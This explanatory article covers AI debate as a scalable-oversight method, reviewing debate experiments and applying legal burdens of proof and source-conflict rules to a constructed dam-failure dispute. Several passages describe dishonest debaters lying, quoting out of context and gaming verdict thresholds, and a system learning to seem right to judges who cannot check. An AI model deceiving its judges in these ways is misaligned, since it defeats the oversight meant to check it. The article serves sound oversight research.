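# Burden of proof and default verdicts when AI debaters' evidence conflicts

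## How judges decide debates that cite evidence

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than either debater, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how a weak supervisor can check the work of a stronger system.

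In the simplest form of the game, both agents see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." That is easy to apply when the judge can tell which statements are true, but it is much less clear what the judge should do otherwise.

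The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training debaters to win will also train them to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any one of these statements might have picked the wrong place. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

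The theory also assumes that a dispute can shrink until it reaches something the judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number *x*, and how many lie below *x*/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after enough turns they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime. The judge needs to do only some addition and a single test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick computations can decide any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take) if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can decide problems in the smaller class NP. Irving and colleagues offer these results as analogies. A dispute about what happened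 in the world may never narrow to one checkable item.

Debate also needs some facts that the debaters cannot fake. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it. In the 2018 experiment, the facts were pixels of a handwritten digit, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six of them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a looser game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. They may say anything, including lies, but each may also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. The experiments with text kept this combination of free argument and a small amount of guaranteed evidence.

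### Judging a story without reading it

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) replaced the picture with a science-fiction story, averaging about 27,700 characters, that only the debaters read. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, one correct and one incorrect, to a hard question about the plot. The team took its questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept those that most readers with 45 seconds got wrong and all readers with unlimited time got right. It also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context would settle, so that a single quotation would rarely decide the debate. Since the stories were fiction, general knowledge was of little help, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

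A debate ran like this:

1. The judge read the question and the two answers and gave a starting probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
3. The judge then commented, asked questions or demanded support for a point, and gave updated probabilities, after which each debater replied. The judge saw the replies only once both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have been a clue.
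4. Each speech could run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotation from the story. The judge saw these passages highlighted in yellow and knew that they were verbatim.
5. At each turn the judge chose between another round, at a small cost to their score, and ending the debate on their current probabilities.

The debaters were humans standing in for AI systems more capable than any that existed in 2023. Nineteen people took part, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Their debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and the judge saw only 3.5% of the story.

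The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and has no opponent. The expert was assigned the wrong answer half the time, and had twice the space per turn so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training an AI system on human approval, where a system may learn to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday use, when a person must decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

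Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The difference is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04, from 154 debates and 96 consultancies), and the consultancies began only partway through data collection, while the pool of debaters was changing. With GPT-4 as the expert, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

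In the original proposal, as Michael and colleagues describe it, a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because an honest debater can misread a story and a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. Their judges only had to report how likely each answer was to be the one that the question's writer had marked as correct. Most still decided firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. They also gave weight to claims that weren't backed by quotations. Debaters quoted 362 characters a round, compared with 402 for consultants. The team guesses that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the story can't refute it. A consultant has no such opponent and has to rely on quotations.

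Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate each other about a story the judge could not see. Each debate lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. Arguments were limited to 150 words, or 300 for a consultant. In the main runs, GPT-4-Turbo drafted sixteen versions of every argument, and a second copy of the model, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. The judges were language models and, separately, 21 people who worked through 47 questions.

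| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% |

Without any transcript, the model judges in the 2024 experiment scored 48% and the human judges 60%, so consultancy barely helped the models. Unlike the 2023 experiment, the 2024 one also forced judges to pick a winner in every debate, however little the debaters had shown. The model judge had to finish with "A" or "B", and the human judges entered their confidence in steps of five percentage points on a scale that left out 50%. In the 2023 experiment, judges could end a debate near even odds.

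Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and some later work has also changed the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem, rather than having a passage hidden from it, and must decide whether a stronger model's proposed answer is right. Results for newer model judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one condition debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The percentages from 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence about how well a current model would judge. The hidden-story design is still useful here because it cleanly separates what a judge can check from what a judge has to take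 on trust.

### What the quotation tool checks

In the 2024 experiment, when a debater marked a passage as a quotation, a small program checked it against the story. The program converted both to lower case, stripped their punctuation, and searched the story for the exact resulting string. It tagged the passage as verified if it found a match and unverified if it didn't. The program did not check words that a debater only put in quotation marks, and the judge's instructions were to treat those as unverified too.

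The tags affect verdicts only if the judge is told how to use them. Under Khan and colleagues' early instructions, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The verdicts reflected the difference only after the team rewrote the instructions to tell the judge explicitly not to trust unverified quotations.

A match establishes only that these words occur in this order in the source. This rules out the crudest kind of cheating. Khan and colleagues point out that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not tell. Model judges did do worse when the team removed quotations.

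A match does not establish that the quoted sentence is true, since a character in a story or the writer of an official report can be mistaken. It also does not show that the quote preserves the passage's meaning. If a source reads "nobody could claim that the gate was sound", a debater can quote "the gate was sound" and the program will verify it. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater can even quote a question as a statement.

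An accurate quotation can still mislead when it is taken out of context. In one of the sample debates that Khan and colleagues print, the debaters disagreed about what a boy called Eddie and his friend Teena did on a hike. The debater with the wrong answer quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes at length, as though he had given it on the walk. The opponent replied with the line in which Teena's mother asks for the explanation, which places it in a conversation at dinner, after the hike. Both quotations were genuine, and the misuse was exposed because the opponent had read the rest of the story. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that the way a debater frames truthful evidence can affect how the judge interprets it, so a procedure may verify the right proposition and still leave the judge with a reading that the debater chose.

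An unverified tag is weak evidence against a claim. A single miscopied word makes a quote fail the match, and the program never checks paraphrases, even accurate ones. Nobody has checked an unverified claim, and it may well be true.

### The failed dam

In a constructed example, a dam fails on the night of 9 May, during a storm, after water rises over its crest. The judge must decide whether poor maintenance caused the failure. Debater A argues that it did, while Debater B argues that it did not and that the storm was more than the dam could handle. Both debaters have read a file of several thousand pages containing inspection reports, the owner's maintenance log, water-level readings and weather records. The judge has read none of it, and sees only the arguments and any quotations that a tool has matched against the file.

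Suppose first that the debate comes down to two quotations. Debater A quotes a state inspector's report, written after the collapse: "The spillway gate received no maintenance in the two years before the failure." Debater B quotes the owner's log for 12 March of the same year: "Spillway gate greased and tested, opens fully." The quotations contradict each other, so either the inspector missed a service that took place or somebody logged one that didn't. The tool verifies both quotations, but it can't show which is true because it only checks that each sentence is in the file.

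Without the inspector's report, Debater B still has the verified log entry, but Debater A has no document that mentions neglect and must argue from the timing of events. The operator sent the command to open the gate at 21:00. The reservoir kept rising at the same rate for the next two and a half hours, before the heavy rain arrived at 23:30. Debater A argues that an open gate would have slowed the rise, so the gate never moved, and that it never moved because nobody had maintained it. Debater A can quote the times from the file, but not the conclusion. The argument may be correct, but it is unverifiable, because the judge cannot check how much water an open gate would have let through or whether a well-maintained gate might have jammed for some other reason.

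In the remaining version, the file contains neither the log entry nor the hourly readings. Debater A quotes an inspection from the previous autumn that found rust on the machinery that lifts the gate. Debater B quotes the local weather station, which recorded its heaviest rainfall since it opened. The tool verifies both quotations, and neither debater disputes the other's. But the quotations don't establish whether the rust kept the gate shut or the storm overwhelmed the dam with the gate wide open. The debaters use up their rounds without finding evidence on either point, and the judge still has to return a verdict.

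## What burden of proof, presumption and default verdict mean

Courts often face the same problem as the judge in the dam debate: the evidence has run out, and somebody still has to win. Lawyers have several rules for this, and they call more than one of them the burden of proof. A debate judge needs to keep five things apart:

- The burden of production falls on the side that must put forward some evidence on a point before the judge will consider it. If that side offers nothing, it loses the point at once.
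- The burden of persuasion falls on the side that loses a point if, once all the evidence is in, the judge is not convinced of it.
- The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a point before the judge counts it as shown.
- A presumption is a rule that the judge accepts a claim until the other side brings enough against it.
- A default verdict is the answer the judge gives to the whole question when the debate has not settled it.

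"Burden of proof" on its own usually means the burden of persuasion.

### How courts divide the burdens

*A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, a 2009 paper on legal reasoning by Prakken and Sartor, illustrates the difference with a disputed contract. The plaintiff says that he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. He must produce evidence of both, and by the end the court must think it more likely than not that both happened. Suppose he does this and the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted. If she offers no evidence of insanity, the judge must rule that she was sane. If she offers some, she must still persuade the court that she was probably insane. If the evidence on her sanity is evenly balanced, she loses that point and the plaintiff wins the case.

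In this example each side has both burdens for its own claims, but criminal courts split them. Someone accused of murder who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, because prosecutors can't be expected to anticipate every possible defence. Once the accused has done so, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not self-defence. If the evidence on self-defence is evenly balanced, the court acquits.

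The burden of production is light. Some courts require only a "scintilla of evidence", while others require enough that reasonable people could disagree. The burden of persuasion is heavier, requiring proof that a claim is more likely true than not in most civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones.

Lawyers also talk about a burden that shifts back and forth during a trial. Prakken and Sartor call this the tactical burden, and no law assigns it. A side has it whenever that side would probably lose if the exchange stopped then. When Debater A quotes the inspector's report that nobody maintained the spillway gate, Debater B needs to answer. Once Debater B quotes the log entry for 12 March, the tactical burden may return to Debater A. The burden of persuasion stays on the same side throughout.

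A legal presumption is usually a rule that once a party proves one fact, the court takes another to be true unless somebody shows otherwise. In Prakken and Sartor's example, a person who proves that they bought something and took delivery of it counts as its owner, and anyone who disagrees must prove that a later event ended the ownership. Some presumptions reflect what is usually true, while others exist for fairness, for example because one side has better access to the information. Either way, a presumption gives the other side something to prove. Allen (2025), writing about criminal trials, argues more broadly that virtually all evidentiary devices manipulate the burden of persuasion.

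A presumption about one claim is different from a default verdict. A judge might presume that every entry in the dam owner's log is accurate, and so accept that somebody greased the gate in March. Debater A could still win by showing that the owner had neglected some other part of the dam. A judge with no presumption about the log still needs a default verdict in case the debate ends unresolved.

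### When the required proof is impossible

Sometimes the side with the burden of proof has no way to meet it. Lawyers call this *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. Suppose a company patents a process for making some product, and a rival starts selling the same product. The company would normally have to show that the rival used its process, but only the rival knows what goes on in its factory. A court can either presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows that it used another, or give the company the right to obtain the rival's records.

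Debater A has a similar difficulty with the claim that nobody serviced the spillway gate for two years. Debater A cannot prove this by quoting the log, because a quotation can show what is in a file but not what is missing from it. Debater B could disprove the claim by quoting one entry that records a service in that period, so it makes sense to ask Debater B to produce one, even though Debater A made the claim. In court, the usual reason for such a reversal is that one party has better access to the evidence. That reason does not apply here, because both debaters have read the whole file.

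The drawback of reversing the burden is that if a mechanic serviced the gate but never recorded it, the judge will treat the service as though it never happened. Giving the judge the complete log would let somebody check that there is no entry, but the judge would have to read it, and debate is supposed to spare the judge that work. Even the complete log would not help the judge check Debater A's unverifiable argument about the rising water.

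### Burdens as rules for arguments

Argumentation theory studies how arguments support and attack each other. Prakken and Sartor use it to specify what the burden of persuasion involves. One argument can attack another by supporting the opposite conclusion, as the log entry does to the inspector's report. Another kind of attack, called an undercutter, targets the link between the evidence and the conclusion, for instance by showing that a witness was not in a position to know.

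When two arguments conflict and the judge has enough reason to prefer one, that argument strictly defeats the other. Otherwise, they defeat each other. The side with the burden of persuasion must strictly defeat every argument against its claim, while its opponent only needs one of those arguments to end in mutual defeat. The standard of proof determines how much stronger an argument must be to strictly defeat another. On the balance of probabilities, it only has to be slightly stronger. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, the judge must be certain to accept it when considering only those two arguments.

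An argument's attacker may itself be under attack, so the judge works backwards from the end of the exchange. An argument with nothing left standing against it is "in", and any argument that it defeats is "out". Suppose Debater B has the burden of showing that somebody serviced the gate in March. Debater B quotes the log, Debater A quotes the inspector's report, and the judge has no reason to trust either document more, so Debater B loses the point. If Debater B then finds a footnote in which the inspector admits to having seen no records from after January, the footnote undercuts the report. The report is now out and the log entry is back in, so Debater B wins the point without adding any support for the log.

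Without a burden of proof, the judge could be convinced that the log claim is true, convinced that it is false, or undecided. With a burden, the claim either succeeds or fails, and it fails if the judge is undecided. A failed claim may still be true because, as Prakken and Sartor stress, the judge only has to remain unconvinced for it to fail.

A simple version of this method gives one side the burden throughout, which does not fit the contract case, where the plaintiff has to prove acceptance and the defendant has to prove insanity. Prakken changed the method in 2001 so that each statement could have its own allocation. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, developed a computer model in which each claim also has its own standard of proof. They define three standards, using only arguments whose premises all hold:

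- Scintilla of evidence requires at least one such argument for the claim.
- Best argument requires an argument for the claim that outranks every argument against it.
- Dialectical validity requires an argument for the claim and none against it.

The claim that somebody serviced the gate in March can pass or fail depending on the standard:

| State of the evidence | Scintilla of evidence | Best argument | Dialectical validity |
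|---|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot rank the log and the report | passes | fails | fails |
| The judge trusts the log more | passes | passes | fails |
| The judge trusts the report more | passes | fails | fails |
| The footnote undercuts the report | passes | passes | passes |

In the top row, the two documents are the same under every standard, but Debater B wins the point under scintilla of evidence and loses it under the others. Scintilla of evidence is too weak to decide the dispute, because the opposite claim, that nobody serviced the gate, also passes it. It suits the burden of production, where the judge only wants to know whether there is anything to discuss. Gordon and colleagues prove that a claim and its denial can never both pass either of the stricter standards.

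Gordon and colleagues also return to the murder trial. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the accused with a knife, and another that the accused had time to run away. The jury has no reason to prefer either witness. In a criminal court, the plea of self-defence stands unless the argument against it outranks the argument for it, so the plea succeeds. In a civil court, the argument for it must outrank the argument against it, so the plea fails on the same testimony. They compare this with the case of O.J. Simpson, who lost a civil case after a criminal jury had acquitted him of murder over the same killings.

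The result on one point can affect the rest of the debate. If Debater B fails to prove that somebody serviced the gate, then in this model every argument that relies on the service also fails, however strong it is otherwise. Some logicians object that an argument the judge has not refuted should keep some of its force. Gordon and colleagues answer that the side with the burden had its chance and lost that part of the dispute. This is reasonable as a rule of procedure, but it discards information, because a judge who thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody serviced the gate then reasons as if the chance were zero.

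### A threshold based on the cost of mistakes

A judge who works with probabilities can set the standard of proof by asking how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that Debater A's answer is right. Let L_A be the loss from wrongly finding for A, and L_B the loss from wrongly finding for B, and suppose a correct verdict causes no loss.

If the judge finds for A, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that this is a mistake, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_A. If the judge finds for B, the expected loss is *p* × L_B. Finding for A is better when

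(1 − *p*) × L_A < *p* × L_B

which rearranges to

*p* > L_A / (L_A + L_B).

Suppose that wrongly blaming poor maintenance for the dam's failure would do three times as much harm as wrongly clearing it. With losses of 3 and 1, the threshold for finding for A is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the probability that A is right is 0.7, finding for A has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, while finding for B has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The judge should therefore find for B, even though A is more likely to be right. If the losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5.

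The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so losses of 300 and 100 give the same 0.75. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes this point about criminal trials. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, so they don't by themselves justify the high standard of proof, although people often cite them as the reason for it. Likewise, the importance of a question alone doesn't give a debate judge reason to demand more proof from one side.

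The threshold also doesn't determine how strong the debate's evidence must be, because *p* includes the judge's prior belief. Kaplow (2024) restates burdens of proof in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. If the judge starts at even odds, a threshold of 0.75 requires a likelihood ratio above 3. If the judge starts at 20% for A, the odds against A are 4 to 1, and the ratio must exceed 3 × 4 = 12. Evidence that is six times more probable if A is right would raise A from 20% to only 60%. In the hidden-story experiments, judges began near 50%, so the probability of the answer closely tracked the strength of the evidence, but the two can differ widely on questions where the judge already knows something.

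A threshold of this kind is very different from a burden that only breaks ties. Prakken and Sartor, in *A logical analysis of burdens of proof*, a short abstract with the same title as their full paper, describe the burden of persuasion as settling who loses "if the evidence is balanced". The full paper's definition is broader and allows for any standard. Suppose A has the burden:

| Probability that A is right | Burden applies only to ties | Threshold of 0.75 |
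|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B | B |
| 0.5 | B | B |
| 0.6 | A | B |
| 0.8 | A | A |

The tie-breaking rule affects the verdict only at exactly 0.5. Khan and colleagues' human judges could not choose 50%, so the rule would never have applied to them. A threshold of 0.75, by contrast, would have reversed every verdict for A given with 55% to 70% confidence. The study's model judges gave no probability to compare with a threshold. Whoever runs a debate with such a judge has to put the rule into the judge's instructions and hope the judge follows it.

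The formula assumes that the judge's probabilities are well calibrated. A judge who says 80% but is right only 60% of the time will find for A too often. The formula also assumes that the judge must choose a side. If the judge can abstain, there are two thresholds instead of one, and they depend on the penalty for abstaining.

### Single claims and the whole verdict

A judge can apply a standard of proof to each claim separately or to the verdict as a whole, and the two methods can produce different winners. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (Allen and Stein, 2013) gives an example in which a plaintiff has to show that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. The two claims are independent and each is 70% likely, so each passes a standard of more likely than not, but the probability that both are true is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The plaintiff should win on the usual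 understanding of the law, but would lose if the standard applied to both claims together. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

Debater A faces the same problem. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the owner neglected the gate and, if so, a 70% chance that the neglect caused the dam to fail. A judge who assesses each claim separately accepts both and finds for A, although A's answer has only a 49% chance of being right. The gap grows with the number of steps. If an argument has seven independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 48%.

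Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, proposes comparing the probabilities of the two sides' stories, rather than asking whether one exceeds 0.5. The defendant then has to offer a particular story and can't add up every way the plaintiff might be wrong. In the dam case, the remaining 51% consists of a 21% chance that the owner neglected the gate but the neglect made no difference, and a 30% chance that there was no neglect. Debater A's story is more likely than either. Allen and Pardo (2023), in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, move further from numbers and argue that legal proof is best understood as a comparison of explanations.

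Whether comparing stories suits a debate depends on how the question is worded. Debater B answers that poor maintenance did not cause the failure, which is true in both of the remaining cases. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the judge should find for B, and comparing A's story with each alternative separately would give the wrong verdict. But if the question had offered two specific answers, that neglect caused the failure or that the storm overwhelmed a well-kept dam, and the judge knew that one of them was correct, only the 49% and 30% probabilities would matter. A's answer would then have a 62% chance of being right. The hidden-story experiments used questions like this.

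### Whoever asserts must prove

An old legal maxim places the burden of proof on the person who asserts something, not on the person who denies it. This gives a clear result in most lawsuits, because the plaintiff is asking the court to act, and the court won't act if the plaintiff proves nothing.

The maxim that whoever asserts must prove does not settle a debate between two answers, because both debaters assert one. Suppose Debater A blames a dam's failure on poor maintenance and Debater B blames a storm. If neither proves their answer, both lose under the maxim, but the judge has to pick a winner. Whether Debater B is asserting an answer or only denying A's depends on how the question is phrased. If the question is whether the dam would have failed even with good maintenance, Debater B is the one making the assertion. Gordon and colleagues treat a claim and its denial as a single dispute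 because any argument for one is an argument against the other. A default verdict therefore needs some other basis, such as a difference in the losses that each wrong verdict would cause.

The maxim is more useful for individual claims made during a debate. Walton (2010) points out that even people deciding together where to have dinner, with no winner or loser, have to back up their arguments. Someone who recommends Ricardo's because its food is organic must give some evidence for that claim if the others question it. Similarly, Debater B should have to point to the log entry for the March service, and Debater A to the readings that show the reservoir rising after the operator sent the command to open the gate. A judge can require this evidence from both debaters without deciding in advance which of them loses if the whole debate is inconclusive.

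Accounts still differ on what counts as a challenge. On one view that Gordon and colleagues describe, asking a critical question is enough to put the burden back on the person who made the claim. On another, the challenger must first bring some evidence. Either rule would cause trouble if it applied to every challenge in a debate with strict length limits. Asking "How do you know?" takes far fewer words than answering it, so a debater could use up the opponent's space with questions. But if every challenge needed evidence, a debater could make a string of unsupported claims and leave the opponent to disprove them.

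Gordon and colleagues handle this by sorting an argument's premises by what it takes to dispute them. Some always need support. Others, called assumptions, hold until somebody questions them. The rest are exceptions, which count against the argument only if the opponent supplies evidence. When Debater A relies on the inspector, Debater A must show that the inspector is an expert and wrote those words. The judge can assume that the inspector had evidence for them until Debater B asks what it was. But Debater B must support any claim that the inspector is unreliable. This avoids the problem of impossible proof, because it is easier to find one case of unreliable behaviour than to show that there has never been any.

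Prakken and Sartor note that judges in Dutch and Italian civil courts must accept a factual claim that the other party doesn't contest. A debate judge could adopt the same rule, but it would be unfair in the last round of a debate where both sides write at once, because a debater could save a false claim for that round and the opponent would have no chance to contest it.

### Kaplow's objection

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow mainly criticises the usual standards of proof for treating people's behaviour as fixed. These standards depend on how likely it is that the person in court did something harmful, but Kaplow thinks courts should also consider how the standard affects everyone else. If it is easier to hold people liable, fewer of them will do harmful things, which he calls deterrence, but some will also give up harmless or useful activities for fear of a mistaken verdict, which he calls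 chilling. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind a small change would prevent, and on how much good or harm those acts do. Courts should demand strong evidence if a rule would put many people off useful work and deter hardly any serious harm, while fairly weak evidence might be enough in the opposite situation.

A stricter standard of proof can increase, rather than reduce, the number of innocent people whom courts hold liable. It makes people less afraid to engage in harmless activities that might look suspicious, so more of them do so and more end up in court.

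The formula with L_A and L_B partly answers this criticism, because it accounts for the harm mistakes do. Kaplow compares legal standards with medicine, where it would be absurd to operate on everyone with a better than even chance of having a disease, regardless of the disease or the risks of surgery. He thinks similar weighing is right when a decision concerns future conduct, such as a regulator's decision whether to approve a drug. A debate about whether to take some action is similar. His objection has more force when verdicts also reward and punish the debaters, as they do in training. A debater that learns to win will learn what the threshold lets it get away with, which will change the evidence that reaches the judge. Economists have used game theory to study how the placement of the burden affects what parties disclose.

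Allen and Stein reply that Kaplow's proposal would need an "essentially, infinite" amount of information. They also argue that the law already deals with much of what concerns him, because it defines wrongdoing in terms of what people knew when they acted. They add that his thresholds amount to likelihood ratios, whereas a court should base its decision on the probability of guilt given everything it knows.

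The complaint about information is serious for courts, and Kaplow himself says that the evidence needed to recommend actual thresholds is not readily available. It is less serious for AI debate, because a developer can train the same debaters under several thresholds, on questions with known answers, and count the mistakes. The best threshold for those questions may not be the best one for questions that nobody can check, however. The point about definitions of wrongdoing hardly applies, since a question about why a dam failed involves no such definition. The last point applies in full, because the people who live below the next dam need to know how likely the verdict is to be true, however the developer chooses the threshold.

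## When two cited sources contradict each other

The quotation tool does not check whether a sentence is true, so both debaters can have verified quotations that contradict each other. In the dam debate, Debater A quotes a state inspector who wrote that the spillway gate "received no maintenance in the two years before the failure". Debater B quotes the owner's log, which records that the gate was greased and tested in March, two months before the dam collapsed. Both quotations are real, so the judge has to decide how much to believe each document.

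Some conflicts between sources don't affect the verdict. *ECon* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models handle conflicting evidence, separates disagreements about the answer from disagreements about facts that may not affect it. One example asks whether pickled cucumber is ever red. Both passages describe cucumbers pickled in red Kool-Aid, so the answer is yes even though one passage calls Korean pepper powder red and the other calls it green. A debate judge can ask both debaters whether the verdict would change if the opponent's source were right, and drop the point if it wouldn't.

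### Apparent and real contradictions

Two sentences contradict each other only if they concern the same thing at the same time and use their words in the same sense. Debaters quote short passages, so the detail that would reconcile two documents is often missing. The judge can ask for it:

| Source of the conflict | How it could arise in the dam debate | What to ask the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Date | By "the failure", the inspector turns out to mean an earlier incident, when the gate jammed the previous autumn, before the March service. | What period does each sentence describe, and what period does the question concern? |
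| Scope | The dam has two spillway gates, and the mechanic greased the other one. | Exactly which gate does each author mean? |
| Definition | The inspector counts only a full service as maintenance, while the mechanic counts greasing. | What would each author accept as maintenance? |
| Missing context | The log entry appears under the heading "Work planned for March". | What comes immediately before and after the quoted words? |
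| Real contradiction | Both authors mean the same gate, period and kind of work. | How did each author know, and why might one of them be wrong? |

Differences in date are easy to overlook. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write conflicting passages, then had people check 200 pairs. The automatic labels were correct for 92% of them, and most errors came from ambiguous questions. For example, two passages can give different answers to "Who was the president of the United States?" and both be correct, because the question gives no date.

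Another of their pairs concerns the length of a British prime minister's term. One passage says that a prime minister stays in office as long as they have the monarch's confidence, while the other cites a 2011 law that set a five-year period. Much of the conflict disappears if the first passage is about how long one person may hold the office and the second is about the time between elections.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) illustrates a conflict of scope with the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence contradicts this for healthy people but supports an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three model judges rejected the claim outright, with an average confidence of 0.96. A better response would have been to ask which wearers the claim was about.

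The missing detail usually helps one side. If the log entry describes only planned work, Debater A, who has read the file, will want the judge to know. The judge's question matters most when Debater A has not noticed the heading or has run out of space.

### Rules for choosing between sources

If the contradiction is real, the judge needs a way to choose, and the simplest is to count the sources on each side. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a majority vote fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. It also fails in the dam debate if three local newspapers repeat the inspector's sentence, because the count is then four to one for Debater A although only one person investigated the gate.

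A judge could instead trust the newer document. This works well for laws and technical standards, where a later version often replaces an earlier one, though some later documents amend only part of an earlier one and leave the rest in force. For questions about past events, the newer document may be less reliable. The mechanic wrote the log entry on the day of the supposed service, while the inspector wrote the report after the collapse and had to reconstruct what had happened.

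Trusting the more authoritative source can settle a conflict quickly. Ge and colleagues describe a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. A search finds a BBC article and a conflicting report by Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating website rates as untrustworthy. The BBC is the better guide here. In the dam debate, a state inspector has more authority than the owner's mechanic, but may never have seen the March entry. People also misjudge authority. The annotators in Ge and colleagues' study rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but also classed 69.8% of misleading sources as trustworthy.

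Weighing sources by reliability lets the judge trust one document more without ignoring the other. But a source's general reliability may be weak evidence about the disputed sentence. Suppose 98% of the entries in the log are accurate, but the mechanic added the March entry the morning after the dam failed. The accuracy of the routine entries is then a poor guide to whether the March entry is accurate.

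Finally, the judge can leave the conflict unresolved. Cheng and colleagues consider it more objective for a model to report a conflict and either decline to answer or present both answers, because that leaves the decision to the user. But if a judge did this with every conflict, a single bad source would be enough to keep a question unresolved, however many good sources contradicted it. For example, the Pogba question would stay unresolved because Mehr had published its report.

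Weighing sources by reliability is the best of these rules to start with, because it can take account of what the others get right. A document's date, its author's position and the number of independent witnesses all affect how much the judge should believe it. If the conflicting sources turn out to be roughly equally reliable, the judge should leave the conflict unresolved.

### Weighing the report against the log

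Suppose the debaters agree that a serviced gate would have opened and saved the dam, and that an unserviced one would have stuck. The answer then depends only on whether anybody serviced the gate, and the judge starts at even odds.

The judge has to estimate how probable each document would be under each answer. Suppose an inspector would report no maintenance with probability 0.9 if there had been none, and with probability 0.1 if somebody had serviced the gate, because the inspector might miss the work. The report's likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of Debater A.

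Suppose the log would contain such an entry with probability 0.6 if somebody serviced the gate, since mechanics sometimes forget to write things down, and with probability 0.2 if nobody did. This gives a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3 in favour of Debater B, or 1/3 in favour of Debater A.

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the two ratios:

1 × 9 × 1/3 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 that nobody serviced the gate, so Debater A's answer has a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% chance of being right. Counting sources would have given a tie, and fully trusting the inspector would have given 100%.

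If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge should find for A. If wrongly blaming poor maintenance is three times as bad as wrongly clearing it, the threshold for finding for A is 75%, which is also the probability that A is right. The two verdicts then have the same expected loss, and a small change in the odds or in the relative badness of the mistakes would decide the case.

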